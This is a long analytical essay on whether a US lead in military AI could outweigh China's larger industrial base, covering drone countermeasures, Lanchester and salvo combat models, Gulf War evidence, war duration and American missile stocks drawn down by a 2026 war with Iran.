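Bronk seems right that the dense drone fighting of the Donbas is a poor model for the Pacific, but his argument is about which weapons would matter and doesn't show that counters would come slowly. The evidence on American guided weapons transfers best, because the United States would use similar ones against China. A Ukrainian official told the Post that Russia was definitely sharing with China what it had learned about jamming. The Post notes that the United States might suffer less than Ukraine did, because it has a better air force and better electronic defences.

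If a Pacific war depended on ships, aircraft and complex missiles, both sides would take longer to field new hardware. If the response time and the fielding time both tripled, the window of advantage would triple too. A leader with a two-month window would then have six months, which might be long enough to win, but a leader that was two months too slow would be six months too slow. Slower production would therefore make being first matter more, but it wouldn't favour either side.

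### Would AI speed up the attacker or the defender?

In Ukraine, AI has helped both attackers and defenders. Terminal guidance helps attackers beat jamming, and software that searches drone footage for targets has cut the time for some decisions from days to minutes. For defenders, algorithms trained on sound and flight patterns distinguish real attack drones from decoys, so crews don't waste interceptors. Kostiuk and colleagues also expect AI to help jammers by analysing recordings of enemy signals and producing a tailored response to each. Humans still make most decisions to kill.

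AI seems likely to help most with changes that already take days or weeks. If better software let the United States reprogram its weapons overnight while China needed two weeks, American weapons that rely on radio or GPS would work for more of the war. But writing a patch faster helps only if someone installs it. The JDAM's improved version reached Ukraine months after the problem appeared, and Ukraine says it got no reply when it told Washington that Excalibur shells were failing. An American official told the Post that fixes sometimes took hours or days, but gave no examples.

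Ruzic describes a theory of "dissipative warfare", published in the Chinese army's newspaper, which treats the time Western forces spend on human review and certification as an opening to attack. A country that checks its AI's work thoroughly could lose some of its lead to a rival that doesn't. But the rival would also make more mistakes, and could easily jam its own side's radios.

The larger producer may have an advantage in training data. AI for recognising targets learns from battlefield footage. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, quotes a Ukrainian developer who talks of feeding it 2 million hours of video. A side flying ten times as many drones can collect footage far faster, including footage of how its drones fail. The United States might begin a war with the better model, but China's might improve faster at hitting American equipment.

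AI would have less effect on the responses that took longest in Ukraine. A good model might have suggested cheap interceptor drones in 2022, when Ukraine was firing million-dollar missiles at Shaheds. Ukraine would still have had to build thousands of interceptors, place microphones across the country and train the crews. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine found no way to shorten the training.

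## Does better AI keep winning battles, or is good-enough AI in large numbers sufficient?

The formula for a rival's response time includes the number of counters it needs, which has so far been assumed. When machines fight each other directly, that number depends on how many ordinary machines it takes to beat one excellent one. If it takes three, China's factories could probably supply them. If it takes thirty, China would struggle to build enough, and if the number keeps rising as AI improves, China might never catch up.

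### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out two simple models of this trade-off during the First World War. In the first, every unit can see its enemies, and once it has destroyed one it aims at another. MacKay (2006), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the mathematics. Suppose there are R red units and G green ones. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red units an hour. Then:

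- red's losses per hour = g × G
- green's losses per hour = r × R

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant during the battle. Red wins if this quantity is positive, and green wins if it is negative. A side's strength is therefore its quality (r or g) multiplied by the square of its numbers (R or G), which is why this is called the square law. Doubling a side's quality doubles its strength, but doubling its numbers quadruples it, because the extra units add firepower and also give the enemy more targets to destroy.

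In the second model, each side knows only roughly where the other is and fires into the area, as artillery often does. A bigger force now loses more, since a random shell is more likely to hit something. As The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) explains, each side's losses are proportional to the product of both forces' sizes. This time rR − gG stays constant, so strength is quality times numbers. This is the linear law, and it also describes a series of one-on-one duels.

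### Three hundred jets against 950 drones

In January 2026 Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They ask how war would change if AI removed the bottleneck of human brainpower. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of their cases, in which 300 autonomous jets with a nine-to-one advantage in quality face 950 simpler drones.

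Under the square law, the drones win narrowly. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, which leaves about 304 drones. Under the linear law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300 = 2,700 and the drones' is 950, so the jets win with about 194 left.

The results differ because "nine to one" means something different under each law. Under the linear law, the jets destroy nine drones for every jet they lose, however many drones there are. Under the square law, they do so only when the two sides are equal in number. If 950 drones can all shoot at 300 jets, the jets begin by destroying fewer than three drones for each loss. ScienceBlog says the swarm always beats jets that can kill nine enemies for every loss, but 300 jets that kept up that rate would destroy 2,700 drones.

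The square-law result is also a close one, and small changes can reverse it:

| Change to the square-law case | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drones | 304 |
| The jets' quality is 11 instead of 9 | Jets | 89 |
| The jets' quality is 11, and there are 20% more drones | Drones | 556 |
| Decoys draw half of the jets' shots | Drones | 705 |
| The drones arrive in two groups of 475 | Jets | 200 |
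| The drones know only roughly where the jets are | Jets | 133 |

(The last row assumes that the drones start out destroying jets at the same rate as before, but find them harder to hit as fewer remain.)

To offset a doubling of quality, a rival needs 41% more machines under the square law and twice as many under the linear law. The AI leader would therefore prefer battles in which only it can see, while the rival, as the larger producer, would prefer that both sides see everything.

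Neither law reliably predicts battles. The Dupuy Institute reports that in two sets of historical battles, the ratio of forces was a poor guide to who won. Large battles consist of many smaller fights, some closer to one law and some to the other. The square law also assumes that nobody wastes shots on wrecks, that each side can bring all its units into action at once, and that the loser fights to the last machine. Real soldiers under fire take cover and shoot back less. The laws are more useful for seeing how numbers and quality trade off than for predicting who would win a war over Taiwan.

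### When the defender can shoot the weapons down

Lanchester had guns in mind. Missiles and attack drones arrive in salvos, and a defender can intercept some of them before they hit. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer and researcher, devised a different model for this. In its simplest form:

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to sink a ship

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five warships can each stop 20 missiles and each sinks after two hits. The fleet loses nothing if the enemy fires 100 accurate missiles, but if it fires 110, ten get through and all five ships can sink. Davis writes that Hughes set out to show that navies should concentrate on fewer and better ships, but found that a weaker, dispersed force could destroy a superior fleet if it struck first with more missiles than the defences could handle. This favours numbers, but it also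 favours whichever side finds the other first, and AI could help a lot with finding the enemy.

Better AI can also change how many missiles an attacker needs. If a defence improves from stopping 90% of missiles to stopping 99%, only a tenth as many get through, so the attacker has to fire ten times as many to do the same damage. But if an attacker's own hit rate rises from 90% to 99%, it gains only a tenth more hits, which its rival could match by building a tenth more drones. Less advanced AI may therefore be enough for attack long before it is enough for defence, and a leader has more reason to keep improving its AI if it wants to protect a few ships or cities than if it wants to hit trucks.

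According to Davis, Hughes's model fits the wide zone in which both sides can strike from a distance, where gathering forces gets them killed. Lanchester's laws apply again once an attacker has suppressed the enemy's drones and concentrates for the final assault. However, Armstrong finds in *The Salvo Combat Model with Area Fire* that missile battles also behave like Lanchester's square law when both sides aim at particular targets, and roughly like his linear law when they fire into an area.

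### The price of three robots

Burdette and colleagues' argument for large numbers depends on price as well as on the square law. According to ScienceBlog, they estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Under the square law, 950 robots could beat 300 J-20s, and they would cost about as much as 202 of the jets, or a third less than the force they beat. A robot aircraft needs no life support or ejection seat, and an air force can store it for years, like a missile, because no pilot has to train in it. But if the linear law applied, the robots would have to be nine times cheaper than the jets to win on an equal budget.

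The estimate may be too favorable to the robots. Bronk put drones that can fly alongside fighters at $20–30 million each, so three would cost $60–90 million, roughly the same as one F-35, which ScienceBlog prices at about $80 million.

The rising price of crewed fighters favors robots. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* cites a 1979 finding by the Pentagon official Norman Augustine that the cost of each new generation of fighters had risen, on average, about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. If a new fighter costs ten times as much as the one it replaces, the same budget buys a tenth as many, so under the square law each has to be a hundred times as effective to be worth buying.

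The same is true of small drones, at the other end of the price range. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones. If only one drone in ten succeeds, those drones score 13 hits for the price of one missile. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls large numbers of cheap but accurate weapons "precise mass".

Burdette and colleagues conclude that the American armed forces should look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". However, their price comparison sets cheap robots against expensive Chinese jets. If China builds cheap robots too, the United States loses the price advantage and faces a country that can make more of them. RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary by someone who has worked on AI at Google and on military hardware, says that whoever can combine AI with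 millions of robots would win a war fought mainly by machines, and that China is the country that can do this today.

### How good can quality get?

The nine-to-one figure describes the advantage of Germany's Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, over propeller-driven American P-51D Mustangs at the end of the Second World War. ScienceBlog attributes this rough estimate to Burdette and colleagues. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs could overcome the jet's advantage. Burdette and colleagues think a nine-to-one advantage is probably about as large as any state can get over a sophisticated enemy.

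If this argument is right, a rival like China would never need much more than three times as many machines as the leader, which is close to China's present lead in new warships. But one aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for a limit on what AI could design. Allied pilots also attacked the jets during takeoff and landing, when they were slow, so the Mustangs' success didn't depend only on numbers.

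Aschenbrenner's preferred comparison, the 1991 Gulf War, is far more lopsided. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* points out that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks in the field as the American-led coalition. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31, which he attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If technology alone could produce a loss ratio of about a hundred to one between forces of similar size, a rival would need ten times as many machines to compensate, even under the square law.

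### Why the Gulf War was so one-sided

Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) disputes that explanation. Two American Marine divisions fought with 1960s tanks that had no thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its modern ones. In hundreds of mock battles at an American desert training centre, Army units with the modern tank nearly always lost to a skilled opposing force that simulated Soviet-designed T-72s. Most of the Iraqis who mattered to the outcome had not given up, either. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 fought back.

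He argues that the coalition's technology was so deadly because the Iraqis made serious mistakes that it could exploit. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand didn't stop modern tank rounds, and it showed the Americans where to shoot. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming, so many crews were sheltering from air raids when American tanks arrived.

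A computer reconstruction of one battle allowed researchers to test this. At 73 Easting, a line on the map of the Iraqi desert, an American cavalry regiment destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The researchers re-fought part of the battle with different technology and different mistakes:

| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
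| Iraqis get a warning but dig in badly | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have no thermal sights, and Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans advance in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles with the same technology they had in the real battle, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Thermal sights let American crews see much further through the sandstorm, but they couldn't see the Iraqis until they were close enough for the Iraqis to see them too.

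Biddle concludes that advanced technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may make little difference between two skilled ones. If so, an AI leader would do very well against an unskilled opponent but much less well against a skilled one. He acknowledges that simulation isn't reality, and this one covered a single battle on flat desert. Still, it is considerably better evidence than a comparison of tank losses, which can't separate the effects of technology and skill.

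For China this is only partly reassuring. The two Iraqi mistakes were easy to fix. A one-word radio message would have given enough warning, and even mediocre AI could remind a commander to send one or to dig the tanks in. But fixing only one mistake hardly helped, so a rival might need nearly flawless forces to hold out against much better weapons. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and Blair doubts that its generals understand war at sea.

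AI also blurs Biddle's distinction between technology and skill, because software that flies a drone or plans a defence supplies some of the skill. A country can copy that software into every machine at almost no cost, which could quickly bring a follower's forces up to a decent standard. AI could also let the leader find mistakes in a defence that any human officer would have thought perfect, and we can't tell from the battles of 1991 how many such mistakes exist.

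### Reasons for better AI to stop helping

According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues expect the fog of war to persist because even brilliant AI can't use information it doesn't have. They add that combining reports from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because computers routinely find good approximate answers to many NP-hard problems, and a commander can usually manage with those. Missing information, such as the location of a submarine that no sensor has detected, is a harder problem.

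An enemy can also supply false information deliberately. ScienceBlog describes the study's "fog of war machines", AI systems that direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when satellites aren't overhead. The idea goes back at least to RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by War on the Rocks. The commentary argues that software for spotting fakes is unlikely to help much, because it needs genuine examples for comparison, and an enemy can hide those examples or add signs of fakery to its real signals.

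Decoys suit a large manufacturer because they only have to look or sound right, and in the earlier table they more than doubled the number of drones left at the end. But the leader can hide its machines too, and would probably do so better with its better AI. If both sides became so hard to find that each could only fire at the other's rough location, the battle would move towards the linear law, which would help the side with a few excellent machines.

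Fuel, speed and payload also limit what AI can add. A jet with six missiles can destroy at most six drones before it has to land, so 300 jets can destroy at most 1,800. If the rival sends 2,000, at least 200 get through, however well the jets aim. Small drones can't carry the best AI. Davis calculates that a powerful Nvidia chip and a spare battery would add about 1.5 kilograms to one, and the battery would run the chip for roughly ten seconds. Most drones therefore leave that processing to a computer on the ground, which doesn't help once the radio link fails.

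Many military tasks may not need the best AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, running on chips about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. It also describes a data set of Chinese origin made for training software to pick out the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. If a small model can already pick out these targets reliably, a much larger one would add little at the moment of attack.

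The small size of the AI on a drone suggests that a follower can get the basic ability to find and hit a target without the best chips or the best models. A lead in AI could still matter, because the leader could use its very large model to design and train better small ones.

### Reasons for it to keep helping

A lead in AI could improve every part of a force at once. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz and Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, discuss AI as a general-purpose technology with direct and indirect effects on national power. Such effects can multiply. If AI makes a force 30% better at finding targets, reaching them, hitting them and surviving to fight again, the force is almost 2.9 times as effective overall. To match it, the rival needs about 1.7 times as many machines under the square law, and almost 2.9 times as many under the linear law.

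The idea that returns to better AI level off has a serious problem, because guidance might be as good as it can usefully get while maintenance, planning and sensing still have a long way to go. But each of those gains has a limit too. For example, once a force can find every target, better sensing can't help it find more.

Better coordination could matter even if no individual weapon improved. In the case with 950 drones, the jets lost when they fought all the drones together but won with 200 jets left when they fought them in two halves. An AI that could see the whole battle and move faster than its opponent might arrange such fights repeatedly. Burdette and colleagues doubt that one brilliant AI general could run everything, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't. They expect mission command to survive, with senior leaders setting objectives and local units deciding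 how to achieve them. That seems right, but a force can catch half of its enemy at a time without one commander running everything, as long as its units share what they know.

Hacking is the most direct threat to the side with more machines. A fleet of 100,000 identical drones may share a software flaw, and an AI leader that found it could disable all of them at once. Building more copies would only add machines with the same flaw. However, Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, for three reasons that AI is likely to change to different degrees.

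Burdette and colleagues think AI could eventually favour the defender by writing software with fewer flaws. But attackers can also target AI security tools, which are themselves software. A state with the best AI would also have an advantage in both attack and defence for some time, because it could fix its own code while searching for flaws in the older code in its rival's weapons.

Aschenbrenner puts most weight on kinds of weapon that nobody has yet imagined, and this is his best argument against relying on numbers. Lanchester's laws assume that each side can hurt the other. If the follower's weapons can't harm the leader's, their quality is zero and adding more of them doesn't help. A hundred ships can't sink something that none of them can detect or reach. But even an invulnerable drone may rely on a vulnerable airfield, as the Me 262 jet fighter did.

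### Evidence from recent wars

The 2026 war with Iran comes closest to a contest between forces with very different AI. American software was already identifying targets faster than forces could strike them, so faster software alone could not have destroyed more. In this one task, the benefit of speed seems to have reached its limit. Choosing better targets might have helped, but public figures don't show how well the targets were chosen.

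The United States also lost very little compared with what it destroyed, so the war fits Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison up to a point. Yet Foreign Affairs judged in June 2026 that the United States hadn't achieved its objectives. The Iranian government was still in place and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz. This shows that a much weaker state can deny a stronger one a quick victory. But bombing has often failed to bring down governments, however good the targeting, so the outcome is poor evidence that better AI had stopped helping to win battles.

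The evidence from Ukraine has the opposite problem, which is that neither side had much better AI for long. CNAS (2024) found that drones hadn't given either side a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's innovations. That could happen even if better AI were very valuable. Patt's figures for units that reprogrammed their own drones suggest that software still made a large difference in 2024. But he compared units by how fast they could update their software, and the faster ones may simply have had better pilots.

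Evidence of this kind can show that a small model is enough to guide a drone into a truck, or that a targeting system has more capacity than an air force can use. It can't show how a force would do against weapons designed by AI far beyond its own, because no such war has happened. A better test would give two forces the same machines but different AI, then measure how many extra machines the side with the worse AI needed to match the other. Armed forces could do this in exercises, much as the American army tests its tank crews in the desert, but they would have good reason to keep the results secret.

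## Would a US–China war last long enough for production to matter?

China's larger industrial base can offset a lead in AI only if the war is still going on when the new weapons arrive. Until then, both sides fight mainly with what they had at the start. How long a weapon lasts depends on the stock (S), how many a country uses each month (e) and how many new ones arrive each month (p). As long as use exceeds output:

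- months of supply = S ÷ (e − p)

Suppose a country has 4,000 missiles and fires 1,000 a month. If its factories add 100 a month, the missiles last about 4.4 months. If they add 600, the missiles last 10 months, and at 1,000 they never run out. The same increase in output helps much more when production is already close to the rate of use. Going from 100 to 200 a month makes the missiles last only 17 more days, while going from 800 to 900 makes them last another 20 months.

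The formula treats output as constant. A country can raise it, but that takes time. If a new missile plant opens after 18 months and the stock lasts 4.4 months, the plant comes too late unless the army has been rationing its missiles. A protracted war is one that outlasts the weapons stocked before it, so that new production affects the result. A war could therefore become protracted for anti-ship missiles after a week but never for ordinary bombs.

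### Why planners expected a short war

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American planners assumed that future wars would be limited in scope and length. The Pentagon therefore ordered fairly small numbers of advanced precision weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *'China Is Watching'*.

There are also reasons to expect a war over Taiwan to be short. China's best chance would be to take the island before American forces arrived in strength, leaving Washington to decide whether to try to take it back. Both sides would lose ships and aircraft much faster than they could replace them, since a destroyer takes years to build and a missile can sink it in minutes. Because both have nuclear weapons, they would also have strong reasons to stop before the war escalated. OODA Loop's *RAND Researchers Explore Scenarios for a U.S. Victory in a War* reports RAND's view that great powers could fight a long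 non-nuclear war in only a narrow range of scenarios.

But fear of nuclear weapons could also lengthen a war, because a government that doesn't dare threaten its enemy's survival has fewer ways to force that enemy to give up.

### A war game that stops after a month

The best-known war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). CSIS set the game in 2026 and ran it 24 times, with teams of experts playing China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. Breaking Defense (2022) lists some of the starting assumptions. China had committed itself to invading, and the United States had decided to intervene. Taiwan's forces couldn't move in the first turn, to represent something like a cyberattack on the island's infrastructure. Japan let American forces use its bases but fought only if China attacked it.

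In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion. The three allies lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and China's losses were also heavy. The long-range anti-ship missiles carried by American bombers were especially useful, but retired general David Deptula warned at a panel covered by Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* that these missiles were in short supply. GovConWire's *CSIS Looks at US Defense Industrial Base's Ability to Back Conflict* reports that in a series of CSIS games, the United States could run out of some long-range precision weapons in less than a week.

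Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* says that most games covered three or four weeks. That is too short for much production. At 800 missiles a year, China would make about 60 in four weeks. It could make far more small drones, but those couldn't carry a warhead across the strait.

Four weeks is also too short for a design lead to produce new hardware. The side with the lead could rewrite software, but any new weapon it used would have to be in service before the war began. The game therefore gives evidence about the first month of a war, but little about whether factories could offset an AI lead after that.

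CSIS warned that an American victory might be pyrrhic. Task & Purpose notes that the losses might give China the chance to invade again with more success. China would rebuild with a much larger shipbuilding industry than the United States has, and the side that replaced its losses first would have an advantage in a second war.

Other games have stopped even sooner. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick described one to Congress in which China landed more than 30,000 troops in the first three days. The players had time for only two moves, so the game ended on day six. War games are often short because the players have other jobs, so a short game isn't a reason to expect a short war.

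### Why the war might go on

China could keep fighting after losing an invasion fleet. It would still have missiles, aircraft and most of its factories, and it could switch to a blockade. In CSIS's *Report Launch*, Mark Cancian, who worked on the invasion game, describes a separate set of 26 blockade games. A blockade could last much longer than an attempt to seize the beaches, because China wouldn't have to land anyone to keep it going.

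Politics could also keep the war going. CSIS says failing to take Taiwan might destabilise the Communist Party's rule. Chinese leaders who believed this would have a strong reason to keep fighting after a defeat. An American president who had lost thousands of troops would also find it hard to accept a bad settlement.

People have often expected wars to be shorter than they turned out to be. In 1914 many Europeans thought the fighting would be over by Christmas, and in 2022 Russia expected to take Kyiv within days. A confident plan for a quick victory is therefore poor evidence that there will be one. But some wars are short, such as the one between Israel and its neighbours in 1967, so history doesn't show that a war over Taiwan would be long.

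In 2025 RAND published nine scenarios for a protracted war with China, ranging from proxy wars to direct fighting. Taipei Times (2025) describes one in which China blockades and invades Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and both sides suffer catastrophic losses, but neither can win. The scenarios are not forecasts, so they don't show how likely a stalemate is.

A long war also needn't be intense throughout. RAND's *The Return of Great Power War* (2022) describes a hypothetical low-intensity conflict spread over much of the world and many years, followed by a high-intensity war in which each side tries to destroy the other's ability to fight. During the low-intensity years, both sides might use so few missiles that their stocks grew. The country with more production would gain more and start the high-intensity phase better armed. Greitens (2025) similarly argues that a war can be protracted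 in several ways, and that armed forces need different plans for each.

### What China and the United States are planning for

Chinese military writing uses the term "national total war". A Pentagon report to Congress describes this as a plan to mobilise civilian industry, technology, logistics and cyber power against the United States, according to Task & Purpose's *Inside China’s plans for ‘national total war,’ according to the Pentagon*. The idea is central to China's planning for a possible war with the United States, according to War on the Rocks' *Total War on Taipei* (2026).

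China's plans for "total" war don't necessarily mean that it expects a long one. "Total" describes how much of the country takes part, and a government might mobilise everything because it wants to win quickly. *Total War on Taipei* is mainly about attacks on Taiwan's will to fight, which would shorten the war if they worked. The plans do suggest that China would have civilian industry ready to help if it failed to win quickly, but that preparation would be useful however long Chinese leaders expected the war to last.

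American planning has shifted towards longer wars since Russia invaded Ukraine, but missile stocks have not kept up with it. Cancian told the Associated Press that the war began to change planners' assumptions but that inventories take time to build. Arostegui (2026) devotes a volume to protracted war with China, including Chinese views of long wars. Greitens thinks visible planning could help deter Beijing by showing that Washington takes the risk seriously enough to invest in preparing.

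### What the war with Iran did to American stocks

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 drew down those stocks. Its first phase lasted 39 days. FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) counts 5,197 bombs, missiles and interceptors used in the first four days. Stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, fell by the largest share. The figures below are estimates, mostly from CSIS, because the inventories are secret.

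| Weapon | Used in the first 39 days | Share of prewar stock | Projected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% | 2029 |
| THAAD interceptor | 190–290 | 53–81% | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | More than 1,000 | About a third | Late 2030 |

The Patriot figures fit the formula well. The United States had about 2,330 interceptors before the Iran war and used roughly 815 to 1,100 a month on average. According to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), it received just 172 in the 2026 fiscal year, about 14 a month. At those rates the stock would last two to three months.

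The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, wants to make 2,000 a year by 2030. If it had already been doing so, and the United States had kept all of them, the stock would have lasted only ten days to three weeks longer, because output would have been almost twelve times as high but still far below the rate of use. A stock large enough to last through the first two months would have helped more than the new capacity.

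But the assumption of constant use proved wrong. Cronkite News (2026) reported an estimate that the United States had used nearly 40% of its THAAD interceptors in 16 days and would run out within another month at that rate, which works out to about day 40. At the ceasefire on day 39, at least a fifth of the interceptors were left, and perhaps almost half.

CSIS's *Last Rounds?* explains why. Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days, but after a week its missile launches had fallen by 90% and its drone launches by 83%. A defender's use of interceptors depends largely on how much the enemy fires, so the United States benefited from luck in which opponent it faced as well as from its own skill. American forces also destroyed enough Iranian air defences to switch from long-range missiles to cheap bombs. A guided bomb costs under $100,000, compared with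 $2.6 million for a stealthy cruise missile with the same payload, but it is a good substitute only if the aircraft can get close to the target and survive.

That would be much harder against China, which has strong air defences and far more missiles than Iran. The Pentagon's counts of China's medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles add up to 1,850. If the United States fired two interceptors at each, it would need 3,700. Before the war with Iran, it had about 2,700 Patriot and THAAD interceptors combined. The comparison is rough, because ships and allies have interceptors too and many of China's missiles might not hit anything important, but it suggests that the stocks were too small for China even then. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026) reports that General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, also warned of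 a shortage that would last into 2030.

Geography makes the usable stock smaller still. CSIS thinks the Tomahawks fired at Iran may have been nearly all of those available in the region, though about two thirds of the worldwide stock remained. American destroyers and cruisers can't yet reload their missile launchers at sea, so in a Pacific war they might have to sail a long way to a port to reload, while much of China's force would be near its own depots.

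### When the war started again

Fighting had resumed by July despite the April ceasefire, though Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, reported that Iran was launching less than before the ceasefire. Korte (2026) gives CSIS's estimate that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of the prewar stock, and about 250 THAAD interceptors. The THAAD estimate was higher than CSIS's April figures implied, since subtracting 190 to 290 from a stock of 360 leaves at most 170. Some new interceptors had arrived earlier than budget documents had projected, but the gap also shows how uncertain outside estimates are.

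The stocks affected American decisions well before they were empty. *The Munitions Reckoning* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 25 July that President Trump had shelved plans to escalate, partly because interceptors were low. Analysts quoted in *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (ABC News, 2026) thought the United States could still fight a full-scale war with Iran. But it may have been unwilling to use interceptors it would need against China.

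A country that keeps a reserve runs short sooner than the formula implies. If the country with 4,000 missiles keeps 1,000 in reserve, it can use only 3,000, which last about 3.3 months instead of 4.4. A country with several possible enemies has more reason to hold a reserve than a country preparing for one war.

The fighting had stopped again by November, when Trump was considering resuming it, according to *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026). By then the war had lasted, on and off, for more than eight months. Production matters more in a war like this than in an unbroken war of the same total length, because factories keep working during each ceasefire while use falls to almost nothing. A three-month pause would give the United States about 43 new Patriots at the 2026 delivery rate, or 500 at a rate of 2,000 a year.

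Rebuilding will be slow even if the war doesn't resume. Park projects in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that the Tomahawks requested in the 2027 budget will start arriving in March 2030. CSIS estimates that a large order can now take more than four years from the budget request to the last delivery. Some stocks should recover much sooner. The United States used more than 1,100 stealthy air-launched cruise missiles, but it had already ordered so many that it should replace them within about a year.

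American forces may have to rely on weapons with ranges under 300 miles, according to Defense News' *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (2026). Japan may also have to wait longer for 400 Tomahawks it has ordered. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) notes that American missile defences in the Western Pacific use the same types of interceptor that the United States fired at Iran.

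### Which side would each length favour?

In a war of a few weeks, existing weapons stocks, bases and training would matter most. Neither Chinese factories nor American design work could make much difference in that time, except in software and perhaps short-range drones. The CSIS game suggests that the United States and its allies would usually stop an invasion, but they would suffer terrible losses, and the game gave the United States more munitions than it has now. A lead in AI would hardly matter unless the better weapons and software it made possible had already been built.

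China's missile factories wouldn't help it much in a short war either. If China fired its 1,850 medium- and intermediate-range missiles at 600 a month, they would last about three months. Its entire output of 800 offensive missiles a year would add about 12 days, even if every new missile were medium- or intermediate-range.

A war of several months to two or three years looks best for China. Its plants could deliver drones in large numbers, its dry docks could return damaged ships to service, and some civilian factories would have had time to convert to military production. Most new American missile orders would still be unfilled. The AI leader could update its software many times and might field some new weapons, but it would need factories to build them in quantity. China would have to keep its factories supplied and working throughout the war.

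Beyond about three years the answer is much less clear. New American plants would be open, allies could have expanded theirs, and the country leading in AI would have had time to use its lead to develop several generations of weapons. In 2016 RAND thought that domestic politics, allies and economics would favour the United States in a long war, but that China's growing ability to strike approaching forces would make a military victory increasingly difficult. The judgment about military victory has held up well, but China's navy and industry have grown a lot since then, so RAND may have been too optimistic about the other factors.

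### Should the AI leader strike early?

If a long war favours the larger producer, an AI leader may be tempted to attack before the rival can respond. The invented contest between drones and jammers shows why. The leader has 50,000 drones when the rival's first jammer appears after month 8. From then on, the rival makes enough jammers each month to cancel 50,000 drones, while the leader adds only 10,000. The leader's usable force falls by 40,000 a month and is gone in a little over five weeks. If the leader attacks at month 6, it starts with only 30,000 drones but has more than three months before its usable force is gone.

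This is a reason to strike early only if the leader thinks its advantage has peaked. If AI progress is accelerating faster in America than in China, America's advantage may be larger next year, and waiting also gives American factories time to build. Striking early is most tempting for a leader that expects its rival to steal its models or catch up soon.

China may have its own reason to act early. Park describes a "window of vulnerability" lasting several years while American missile stocks recover. If Chinese leaders also expected American AI to produce much better weapons by 2030, they would have even more reason not to wait. Park thinks the skill American forces have shown in recent operations may help deter China in the meantime, since China has no recent combat experience.

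An American first strike would have to end the war as well as win the first battles. The war with Iran started with overwhelming American attacks and was unfinished nine months later, even though Iran has a fraction of China's industry and no nuclear weapons. A strike on China that fell short could start the kind of long war in which China's factories matter most. The timing is also poor, because the measured American lead in AI is a matter of months, while the missiles needed to exploit it won't be back in stock until 2029 or 2030.

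## Can the United States mass-produce drones itself?

Weapons that take four years to replace are poorly suited to a long war against a larger manufacturer. Drones can be much cheaper and quicker to build, and since 2023 the Pentagon has been trying to buy them by the thousand.

The idea behind this is Horowitz's "precise mass." He told Lindsay in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that it combines AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and precision guidance, which is about 50 years old and has spread almost everywhere. Countries and militias no longer need an advanced arms industry to strike targets accurately. In the Red Sea, Yemen's Houthis fired drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 at American warships, which shot them down with $2 million missiles. Horowitz thinks America's small stocks of expensive weapons suited campaigns in which a missile had to hit a particular window,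 but not a war between great powers.

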